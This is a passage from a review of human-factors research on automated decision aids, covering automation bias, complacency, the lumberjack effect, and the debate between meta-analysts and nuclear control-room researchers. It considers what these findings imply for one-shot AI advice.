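The readings that reveal a fault were hidden, and students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. For the hardest faults, students also had to adjust the system and watch the response to tell two possible causes apart.

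One group of 14 worked without an aid throughout. Three other groups of 14 each had a different one:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The instruction aid also listed the steps needed to deal with it.
- The repair aid also carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. All the students worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The experimenters had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

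### Routine work and the checking of diagnoses

Students using any of the aids chose the right repair on the first try for nearly every fault that the aid diagnosed correctly. The unaided group did so for 91% of faults in the same blocks. The table compares the three aids, and its last row covers the final block, when students worked by hand again.

| | Diagnosis aid | Instruction aid | Repair aid |
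|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen by hand, compared with the first block | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the repair aid acted on them more than seven seconds sooner. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to less checking. Students with the repair aid also didn't have to find the repair in a menu, which may account for some of the time saved.

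The researchers measured checking directly by working out which readings a student would need to confirm each diagnosis, then recording what share of these the student opened between the alarm and the first repair order. As the session went on, students kept opening about 93.5% of the essential readings but opened fewer of those that were helpful but not essential. They had mostly become more efficient, though a simple count of clicks would have suggested growing complacency.

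Students checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the repair aid completed fewer steps than the other two groups. Those with the aid usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments that would have settled the diagnosis.

### Following a wrong diagnosis after checking it

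When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult. The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ reliably among the three types of aid, but with only 14 students per aid, the study could have detected only a large difference.

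Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed, so skipped checks explain fewer than half of these errors. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed the aid went through the readings at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the students who followed the aid had looked at the evidence without taking it in, and compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something and fail to notice it. The timing alone can't establish this, since the students who caught the error may have slowed down only because they had already noticed a contradiction.

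The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 88 students who all used the repair aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's shorter report on the same experiment, *Misuse of automation*, mentions that students first had to pass a 45-minute skills test, so their errors are unlikely to have come from not understanding the system.

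Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

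These answers support the idea that students looked at the readings without taking them in, but they depend on memory. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember the readings as fitting it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall the readings, but students who rejected it also had more reason to remember them.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had all the necessary evidence in front of them at some point. These errors are the most relevant to one-shot advice, where all the evidence is often visible from the start. For example, someone labelling a photograph of a dog can glance at it with the suggested label "wolf" in mind and move on without noticing the mistake. Counting which evidence people opened would not detect this error.

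### Experience of errors

Half of the 88 students had already met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one before. Among students who had seen no earlier error, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that longer experience with correct advice reduces errors, but there is no sign that it increases them.

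In the groups that worked for longer, an early error lowered students' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered, but their checking did not decline as it did. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen an error. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people check.

Trust and behaviour also diverged in a more recent simulation of a chemical plant. In *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, Ung (2025) had 20 participants diagnose faults with an AI-based tool while many alarms went off at once. When the tool was wrong, participants reported trusting it less but continued to follow its diagnoses. They were also less accurate, slower and less aware of the situation. Wrong advice can therefore make diagnosis slower as well as less accurate when the process is running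 and the evidence is hard to sort through.

### After the aid was withdrawn

In the last block of the 56-student experiment, the three groups that had used aids diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and faster, so two hours with an aid had not measurably harmed their ability to diagnose. Students who had used the diagnosis or instruction aid had become better at controlling the oxygen by hand since the first block, while those who had used the repair aid had become slightly worse. This difference was only just statistically significant, in a comparison that combined the two less automated groups, so the evidence for it is weak.

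Practice is the simplest explanation. Students with the diagnosis and instruction aids had controlled the oxygen by hand during every repair, but the repair aid had done this for its users. All three groups had kept checking the readings, so they had continued to practise diagnosis. This would explain why the repair aid's users did worse only at controlling the oxygen by hand.

This was a less demanding test than the missed conflicts in the air traffic simulation. The aid was absent for the whole block and a red light still signaled each fault, so students did not have to discover that the automation had failed. Manzey and colleagues also point out that these effects develop over months or years in real work, so their experiment may underestimate them.

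Operators usually have to both diagnose faults and control the system continuously. When the aid was withdrawn, their control got worse but their diagnosis did not. One-shot classification resembles diagnosing a fault from a few readings, but it has no equivalent of continuous control.

### Students who had been awake for 20 hours

The same laboratory also compared the diagnosis aid and the repair aid when people were short of sleep. Each of 32 students worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half used the diagnosis aid and half the repair aid. The aid gave each student one wrong diagnosis, late in the second session, which was the daytime session for 16 students and the night session for the other 16.

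Tired students checked more, although the experimenters had thought they might save effort by checking less. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, close to the rate in the 56-student experiment, but only one of the 16 did so at night. But students also reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to the icon.

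Skipped checks contributed more to the daytime errors in this experiment than to the errors in the 56-student experiment. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5% of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. In the 56-student experiment, most of those who erred had opened every necessary reading. Students can evidently make this error with or without skipping checks, and these samples are too small to show which is more common.

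In the last block, when the aid was absent again, students who had used the repair aid took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had used the diagnosis aid did no worse at night. The statistical support is again borderline, but here the harm extended to diagnosis, unlike in the 56-student experiment. Both experiments later became part of the pooled evidence for the lumberjack effect.

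### Attention as a shared cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own assessment. A pilot who stops checking the autopilot and an operator who accepts a diagnosis without reading the gauges both neglect the information that would reveal an error.

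Manzey and colleagues describe how this could build up. Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the saved effort rewards the omission, so they check a little less next time. An error by the aid makes them check more, and this effect is stronger. The process doesn't require a task that unfolds over time. If this account is right, it is the best theoretical reason to expect findings about monitoring to apply to one-shot advice, including overreliance on machine-learning systems.

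The errors in the 88-student experiment mostly fit this account. Ten of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had either missed a necessary reading or could not report what the readings showed. The other student had consciously set the evidence aside, as someone who simply gave the aid too much weight would.

Complacency and automation bias both depend on attention, but they need not rise and fall together. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people with an aid that both raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. Some of them experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the misses made people less complacent about the alarm and reduced omission errors, but it did not make them check diagnoses more carefully or reduce commission errors. They did not apply what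 they had learned about the alarm to the diagnoses, even within the same task. Monitoring a power plant and labelling photographs are much less alike than these two functions, so an inference from one to the other is harder to justify.

Unlike participants in many one-shot experiments, the Berlin students also had competing tasks, which complacency seems to depend on. People with nothing else to do may still withdraw attention to finish sooner or because the work is dull, but evidence about multitasking does not show how strong these other reasons are.

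Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the 88-student experiment if "training" includes encountering a wrong diagnosis, since students who had encountered one rarely followed another. Seeing an aid fail seems to have a different effect from being told that it can fail.

### Checking and return-to-manual performance

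If withdrawn attention also caused the out-of-the-loop effect, people who checked diagnoses less should cope worse without the aid. In the 56-student experiment, students with the repair aid checked the hardest faults least and later controlled the oxygen worst, but their diagnosis, the skill that checking exercises most directly, did not suffer. By skipping the adjustments, they may have lost a little practice with the controls, though far less than they lost by having the aid carry out every repair. Because the experiment compared groups, it cannot show whether the individual students who checked least also struggled most afterwards.

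The sleep experiment is stronger evidence that people can have trouble working by hand without becoming more likely to follow wrong advice. At night, students checked more and were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, yet those who had used the repair aid had more trouble working by hand. Tiredness alone does not adequately explain this, because students with the diagnosis aid were just as short of sleep.

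An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulation suggests the opposite. *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared an aid that recommended a diagnosis and repair with one that also carried out the repair unless the operator objected. The aid failed completely in a tenth of the trials, and operators had to diagnose faults by hand. Those who had used the less automated aid slowed down more. Those with the more automated aid had used the time it freed to inspect the system, which seems to have helped them understand faults without it.

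Manzey and colleagues offer a reason for the conflict with their own results. The aid that allowed objections waited for a fixed period before acting, so operators gained nothing by agreeing quickly and could use the time to check. The repair aid in the later experiment acted as soon as the student confirmed, which rewarded a quick response. Similar aids can therefore encourage opposite habits. Most one-shot tasks resemble the later version, because accepting the suggestion brings up the next case.

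A more convincing test would vary how attentive people are and then remove the aid. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) tried this with a simulated process-control task in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, using instructions to vary how engaged and accountable participants felt. When the aid failed, participants diagnosed and managed the fault significantly worse, with few differences between the more and less attentive groups. This counts against inattention as the main cause, unless the instructions changed what participants felt more than what they looked at.

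Inattention may also do less harm when an aid disappears than when it is wrong. When the aid was missing, Wickens and colleagues found slower diagnosis and only a modest loss of accuracy, which they attributed to complacency. Someone who has paid little attention may still work out the answer if the aid gives none, but may never try if it gives a wrong one.

By checking the aid, the Berlin students could keep up their diagnostic skill but still lose practice at controlling the oxygen. A person labelling photographs needs only one skill, judging what the photographs show. If they stop examining the photographs, they become more likely to accept a wrong label and also stop practising that skill. Failing to check could therefore predict unaided performance better in a one-shot task than it did in the life-support simulation, at least after long use of the aid.

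## Pooled evidence for the trade-off and the nuclear control-room challenge

The two Berlin experiments that ended with a block of manual work supply much of the evidence that more automation makes failures worse. Researchers usually cite that evidence through a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In 2020, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) defended the meta-analysis's conclusions against a study of nuclear power plant crews. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues wrote the paper, and three of the four had also worked on the meta-analysis.

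### Turning results into ranks

Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts could not average them in the usual way and used ranks instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then ranked them again by their results. Two conditions tied on results unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

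Kendall's tau measures how well two such orderings agree. It compares every pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher (C) and those in which it scored lower (D). If there are n pairs, and t of them tie on results, then:

tau = (C − D) / √(n × (n − t))

A tau of 1 means that scores rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every step. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people score lower with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. The more automated aid has the lower score in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

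The meta-analysts then averaged tau over all the experiments that had measured a given outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | 0.51 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | 0.29 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

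All of these averages differ significantly from zero except the one for workload, which falls just short of significance. But they measure only the direction of the results, not their size. An experiment with two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1, so a barely significant delay of one second counts as much as a disastrous failure. A small experiment that misses a real difference scores 0. An experiment in which the middle levels of automation do worst also scores 0, or close to 0. Endsley and Kaber's experiment with moving boxes scored 0.03 for return to manual, although students recovered much worse at some levels than at others.

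The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and got worse in only one. It measures how well the person and a working aid perform together, so an aid that is usually right should improve it in one-shot tasks as well as dynamic ones.

### Where the evidence of a cost comes from

The average of −0.34 for return to manual comes from nine experiments:

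| Task | Tau for return to manual |
|---|---|
| Life-support simulation, day and night sessions | −1.00 |
| Choosing routes with an expert system | −0.84 |
| Life-support simulation, 56 students | −0.82 |
| Controlling a robot remotely | −0.41 |
| Managing faults in simulated spaceflight, one experiment | −0.33 |
| Air traffic control with professional controllers | 0.00 |
| Dynamic control task with a gauge to watch | 0.00 |
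| Eliminating moving boxes | 0.03 |
| Managing faults in simulated spaceflight, another experiment | 0.33 |

Without the two life-support experiments, the average is −0.17 across the remaining seven, which would not differ significantly from zero on the meta-analysts' own test. Excluding Endsley and Kiris's route task as well brings the average to −0.06. The pooled negative effect therefore depends heavily on these three experiments. The route task probably consisted of separate scenarios, so the effect may not require a running process.

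People seem to have trouble returning to manual work even when they have no competing tasks. They had nothing else to do in the route task, the robot task or the task with moving boxes, and the average for these three is −0.41, compared with −0.30 for the other six. Nine experiments are too few for a firm comparison. But complacency seems to depend on competing tasks, so it is unlikely to fully explain this trouble.

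The experiments that most resemble AI advice contribute only to the evidence of benefits. Crocoll and Coury, and later Rovira and colleagues, had people make short, separate decisions with an aid. Their experiments scored 0.71 and 0.84 for routine performance, and Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots scored 1. None of the three has a score for return to manual or for awareness. Wickens and colleagues later wrote that the meta-analysis included only experiments that had measured either awareness or performance after a failure, but five of the 18 have no score for either.

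The meta-analysts defined return to manual as working by hand after the automation had broken down completely, so the return-to-manual average of −0.34 could not include cases of wrong advice. It therefore does not measure how often people follow a wrong recommendation, which is the main concern in research on AI advice.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The meta-analysts also concluded that the harm becomes much more likely when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. For the six experiments that varied automation across that boundary, they reported an average of −0.90 for return to manual. They explained this by the generation effect, since people no longer choose the actions themselves. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where return to manual is a serious concern.

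This advice would count against an AI that labels photographs, since its label is also the answer the person has to choose. But of the six experiments, only the two on life support have a score for return to manual. Their scores of −1 and −0.82 average −0.91, which matches the reported tau of −0.90 apart from rounding. The experiment with day and night sessions compared only two aids, so any significant difference against the more automated one would have scored −1. The statistical support was borderline in both experiments. The tau therefore shows that two experiments, with 88 students in total, found effects in the same direction, not that the relationship is extremely strong.

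These experiments do not place the drop at the boundary between analysis and action selection either. In the 56-student experiment, the drop came when the aid took over carrying out the actions. The instruction aid already selected the steps, but only the repair aid, which also carried them out, left students worse at controlling the oxygen. The other experiment compared the diagnosis aid directly with the repair aid, so it cannot separate the effect of selecting actions from the effect of carrying them out.

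This fits Endsley and Kaber's results with the moving boxes. It also makes the loss found in the pooled evidence less relevant to one-shot advice, where the only action to carry out is a click, which requires no practice.

### Accepted errors as evidence of lost awareness

Some of the experiments measured situation awareness directly, by asking people what they knew about the state of the system. The meta-analysts combined these results with indirect signs, including omission and commission errors. They reasoned that a person who follows wrong advice has not noticed the automation's mistake, and so lacks awareness.

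Under this rule, a person who accepts the label "wolf" for a photograph of a dog has lost situation awareness, even though they had no ongoing process to track. They may have glanced at the photograph too briefly, or looked properly and decided the AI was more likely to be right. Counting the error as lost awareness makes overreliance in a one-shot task evidence for an out-of-the-loop effect by definition.

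The rule also weakens the case that lost awareness explains the lumberjack effect. To test that explanation, researchers need to measure awareness separately from performance. A commission error is bad performance during an automation failure, so it is not independent evidence of lost awareness.

For example, the pooled figures include a score of −0.71 for awareness from the 56-student life-support experiment, although its main evidence of awareness was which readings students opened and whether they followed the wrong diagnosis. When the same laboratory did ask students what the readings had shown, one of the 11 who followed a wrong diagnosis knew that the readings contradicted it. The rule would count all 11 as unaware.

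Direct measures also contributed to the negative average, notably in the route task (−0.84). But awareness improved with more automation in two of the 11 experiments and showed no trend in four others. The average of −0.29 therefore combines conflicting results, some about what people knew and others about the errors they made.

### Students and professional operators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the pooled results applied to professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise.

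Of those four experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers has a score for return to manual, and that score is 0. The meta-analysis therefore contains almost no evidence about how professionals cope when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that it could support predictions about simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but they objected to applying it to complex work such as running a power plant.

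Labelling photographs is simple work in this sense, so their criticism does not exclude it. But whether a task is simple is separate from whether it is one-shot. The students in the life-support simulation also learned their task in a few hours, and it ran continuously. Reading medical scans involves judging separate cases, but may take years of training. Comparing students with professionals, or a laboratory with a control room, therefore does not show which results depend on a task that unfolds over time.

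### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) by reanalysing a 2002 experiment with eight crews of licensed operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. A computerised procedure system helped them work through test procedures, and each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards.

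Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Over about half an hour, the crew or the computer opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the larger relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to notice this and shut a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and an automatic reactor shutdown then each triggered the relief system again, exposing the same stuck valve. If the crew did not close the block valve, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall quickly.

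Measured awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, and the crews' response times, task performance and workload did not differ reliably. These results did not match the lumberjack effect's prediction that crews with more automation would be less aware and handle the stuck valve worse. However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the operators themselves described poorer cooperation with the automation, and more out-of-the-loop difficulty, when it did more of the work.

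Two other simulator experiments in the same presentation also gave little support to the lumberjack effect. In one, at the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without measurably affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This was a fuller test because it measured both the benefit and the possible harm of automation. But the reported statistics imply that it had only six participants. Most of them were engineers without an operator's licence, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

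In the other experiment, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crews helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable episodes. After experts examined these episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses had not occurred. But the level of automation was always high, so the experiment could not show whether less automation would have improved performance.

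### How much the nuclear results prove

With only eight crews, the 2002 experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance, as Wickens and colleagues objected. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. They again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the effect size they assumed. The analysis makes a large negative effect unlikely in these scenarios, but it does not rule out a small one, and a small delay could matter in a nuclear plant.

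The way the researchers measured awareness might explain why it rose, although a lack of data cannot. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. The timing is another weakness, because by the end of a scenario the crew may have worked out facts they did not know when the valve stuck.

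Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* that their critics were applying a double standard, because the meta-analysis had freely accepted indirect measures of awareness. They were right about the inconsistency, but that does not make their own questionnaire a good measure of what operators knew at the critical moment. The evidence about awareness is therefore less reliable on both sides.

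Another experiment on nuclear procedures had the opposite result. Tao compared paper procedures with electronic and computer-based ones and found that a high level of automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. Both experiments involved similar automation in the same industry, so the complexity of nuclear work alone does not explain why awareness rose in one of them. Differences in the procedures or in how the researchers measured awareness may explain the conflict.

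Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings too readily, since the questions concerned the problem under study. The ratings are evidence that experienced operators found the more automated procedures harder to work with. The operators may have compensated by working harder, and the extra effort might not have been enough under greater pressure. But unfamiliarity with a new system could also produce poor ratings, and the lumberjack effect is a claim about operators' performance rather than their ratings.

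Repetition may also have hidden a drop in performance, if the first failure does the most harm. Every crew met a stuck valve at each of the four degrees of automation, so after the first scenario they had reason to expect another. This removed most of the surprise, but the problem was still not easy, and crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of closing the block valve.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between automation's benefits and drawbacks. In a table in their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the lack of a performance effect as a result for routine performance, but they later wrote that the study had not measured routine performance.

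Wickens and colleagues show that one nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect, but they accept that whether the effect occurs among professionals remains an open question. They cite accident reports, which often list lost awareness as a possible cause. These reports are good evidence that experienced operators can fall out of the loop. However, the reports cannot show that this happens more often with more automation, because they leave out the flights and shifts on which operators handled a failure successfully. Jamieson and Skraaning are therefore right that designers of complex systems should not treat the trade-off as an established rule.

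### What counts as a failure of automation

The most basic objection by Wickens and colleagues was that the fault, a stuck valve, was in the plant, while the automated procedure system worked as designed. They said a proper test would need the procedure system itself to disappear or make a mistake, such as recommending a wrong step. Otherwise, they argued, more automation might well help a crew deal with a fault in the plant.

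Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that this definition is too narrow. Automation relies on sensors and other equipment, and when any of these break, operators can lose its help or be misled by it. In 2009, for instance, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight gave a false reading, and the automatic throttle cut engine power as it would for a landing. The throttle followed its programming, but the crew still had to recover from the loss of power. Skraaning and Jamieson also rejected defining automation failure as any behaviour the operator does not expect, because that would include cases in which the operator has misunderstood a working system.

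They proposed three types of failure:

- Elementary failures affect a single function, as when a program contains an error or a component loses power.
- Systemic failures arise from the connections between automation and other parts of a system, as when a sensor supplies false data.
- Interaction breakdowns occur when the design does not suit the people using it, for instance because it hides which mode the automation is in.

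Fifteen commentaries accompanied or followed the article, and they disagreed about how broad the definition should be. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* argued for studying how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson were wary of broadening the definition much further, because one that covers every bad outcome would be hard to test in an experiment.

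Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the three types. For the out-of-the-loop effect, it is more useful to distinguish failures by what they require the person to do. The stuck valve required crews to notice a change in the plant while a computer worked through the procedure, and then to act. If supervising the computer had made them lose track of the plant, they should have done this worse. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of one part of the out-of-the-loop effect, but it did not test how crews cope when the procedure system is unavailable or gives wrong instructions.

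In a one-shot task, the three types of failure mostly have the same result. An AI may label a dog as a wolf because of a programming error or a blurred camera image. It may also have scored "wolf" only slightly higher than "dog", but the screen shows only the top answer. In all three cases, the person sees a wrong label beside a photograph and has to decide whether to accept it.

The cause of an error still matters if the person can see it. Someone who notices that a photograph is blurred has a reason to distrust the label, and with experience they may learn which kinds of photograph the AI gets wrong. Operators in real workplaces can similarly learn when their automation is likely to fail. Most experiments, however, distribute failures at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but cannot predict when. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well people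 would catch errors that follow a pattern, in both one-shot and dynamic tasks.

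## Short timed decisions with cues and recommendations

Human-factors researchers were testing automated advice on separate cases by 1990, long before such advice came from machine learning. They asked whether a faulty aid does more harm when it recommends an answer than when it only supplies information, and most of their experiments found that it does. This resembles the lumberjack effect, but the harm is unlikely to have come from losing track of a process, because each case lasted only seconds and usually didn't affect the next.

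### Friendly, hostile or unknown

Crocoll and Coury (1990) trained people over three sessions to recognise ten friendly and ten hostile aircraft, and to identify any other type as unknown. In the fourth session, they decided whether to fire at each aircraft. Under a "tight" rule they could fire only at hostile aircraft, and under a "free" rule they could also fire at unknown ones. One group had no aid, one saw the aircraft's status, one saw a recommendation, and one saw both.

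The aids were right on 192 of the 200 trials. Galster and Parasuraman report in *Task Dependencies in Stage-Based Examinations of the Effects of Unreliable Automation* that all four groups made the correct decision more than 96% of the time, with no reliable difference between them. All three aids made people faster by similar amounts. The groups differed on the eight trials when the aid was wrong. People who saw only the status were right on 95% of these trials, those who saw only the recommendation on 80%, and those who saw both on 86%.

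Over eight trials, 80% accuracy means an average of 1.6 errors per person, and 95% means 0.4. The recommendation therefore led to about one more error in 200 decisions than the status did, too small a difference to show up in overall accuracy. As a group, people rejected four out of five wrong recommendations. Crocoll and Coury surmised that people had followed the recommendation blindly, which may be true of some people at times but not of the group as a whole.

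A wrong recommendation always pointed to the wrong answer, but a wrong status label could still lead to the right one. For example, if the aid called an unknown aircraft hostile under the free rule, firing was still correct. The status group may therefore have had fewer chances to be misled, depending on which mistakes the aid made.

### Recommendations on a simulated battlefield

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a harder decision. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly artillery and a headquarters, and had to identify the most dangerous enemy and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One of the four aids they used listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with information such as the distance between them, but didn't recommend any. The other three recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the top three or showing only the best. The aids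 were right 80% of the time in some conditions and 60% in others.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the results. When the aids were right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did and helped most when they showed only the best pairing. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list.

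Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think that people using the list still had to judge the value of each option themselves, while people using a recommendation could stop considering alternatives. Endsley and Kiris proposed the same passive processing for their route task, and it can occur in a task without a continuing process. But accuracy alone cannot confirm it, because people can also consider the alternatives and then defer to the aid.

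Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, since a more reliable aid encourages people to rely on it too much. But it makes sense to rely more on an aid that is right more often. Anyone who does so will do better on most trials and worse on the few when the aid is wrong. The greater harm on those trials is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless people would have done better overall by relying on the aid less.

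The article recommends a high level of automation for information but only a moderate level for decisions unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The battlefield results support automating information more than decisions. They give less support to moderate decision automation, because accuracy also fell when the aid ranked every option or offered three.

### Average accuracy and the harm from wrong advice

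An aid can do more harm than another when it is wrong and still be better on average. In *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, Textor (2020) replaced the battlefield with a city map and asked people to dispatch taxis by pairing the taxi and customer closest to each other. One aid listed all the distances in no particular order, another showed the three best pairings, and a third showed only the best. Each was right on 80% of trials. The analysis covered 83 people, about half of them students and half older adults with an average age of 72.

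The table shows accuracy when the map had three taxis and three customers. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the aid was right and wrong.

| Aid | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of distances | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Three best pairings | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Single best pairing | 88% | 64% | 83% |

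The single recommendation had the best results overall but the worst results when it was wrong. The better choice of aid depends on whether some errors matter more than others. A dispatcher can probably accept a few more bad pairings in return for many more good ones, but a commander might not accept even a rare attack on the wrong target.

Wrong distances did no apparent harm, perhaps because people were checking the map. Also, a list with some wrong distances can still show the right pair as closest, whereas the single recommendation was always wrong on these trials. As with the aircraft, part of the advantage of information over recommendations may come from how the experimenter constructs the errors.

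Textor calls the pattern a lumberjack effect and attributes it to people being out of the loop. That term is reasonable if it covers any case where automation's benefits and harms both grow. The out-of-the-loop explanation does not follow, because each map was new and showed everything a person needed to find the right pair.

### Two and a half seconds to find a target

Automating information is not always safer than automating decisions. Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) had 24 people search a display for a target among distractors and report within 2.5 seconds whether it was there. An aid marked a location, recommended "fire" or "no fire", or did both. It was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and each person experienced only one of these rates.

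The location cue improved accuracy at all three reliability levels. The recommendation improved accuracy at 90% reliability, made little difference at 70% and reduced accuracy at 50%. Adding the recommendation to the location cue also made performance worse when reliability was low.

At 50% reliability, a recommendation is no better than a coin toss, because the only possible answers are "fire" and "no fire". A location cue that is right half the time can still save a lot of searching when there are up to 30 distractors. People could therefore have done better with the location cue even if they had treated both with equal care, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that people tolerate unreliable information better than unreliable recommendations.

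Galster and Parasuraman report a different result from an earlier experiment with the same search task, for trials when the aid was wrong. Accuracy fell below the unaided level with either cue, but it fell further with a wrong location than with a wrong recommendation. The location cue could still be the better aid on average, since the average also includes trials when the cue was right.

Cues to the wrong location probably did so much harm because of the time limit. Someone who looks in the wrong place first has less of the 2.5 seconds left to search the rest of the display. A wrong recommendation does not direct the eyes anywhere, so the person can search as usual. People seem to have done this, because their correct answers took about as long with a recommendation as without any aid.

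Another of these experiments, which used only location cues, supports this explanation. Wrong cues reduced accuracy when there were 20 distractors but not when there were 10. People also ran out of time more often after a wrong cue when there was more to search.

Galster and Parasuraman conclude that the more harmful stage to automate depends on the task. They suggest that wrong recommendations matter more than wrong information when people have to weigh several options, and less when the main difficulty is seeing what is there. By that reasoning, if a doctor has only a few seconds to look at a medical scan, an aid that highlights part of it could do more harm than one that names a disease. But their comparison does not establish the rule. The search took 2.5 seconds and the battlefield decision about ten, so the tasks differed in time pressure as well as in the kind of judgement. Giving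 people ten seconds for the same search would help separate these two factors.

### How a time limit imitates a changing process

In a dynamic task, the situation can get worse while a person checks the automation. Checking has a similar drawback in a task made of separate cases with a time limit, because every second spent checking leaves less time to answer. The time limit can make people accept advice they would have rejected with more time, even though nothing on the screen is changing.

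A time limit also turns slow decisions into errors. Suppose a wrong location cue adds one second to a search that would otherwise take two. The person would still find the target if there were no limit, but a 2.5-second limit would turn the delay into an error. Some of the accuracy that people lose in timed experiments may therefore come from delays that would not cause errors in untimed experiments, which are more common in research on machine-learning advice.

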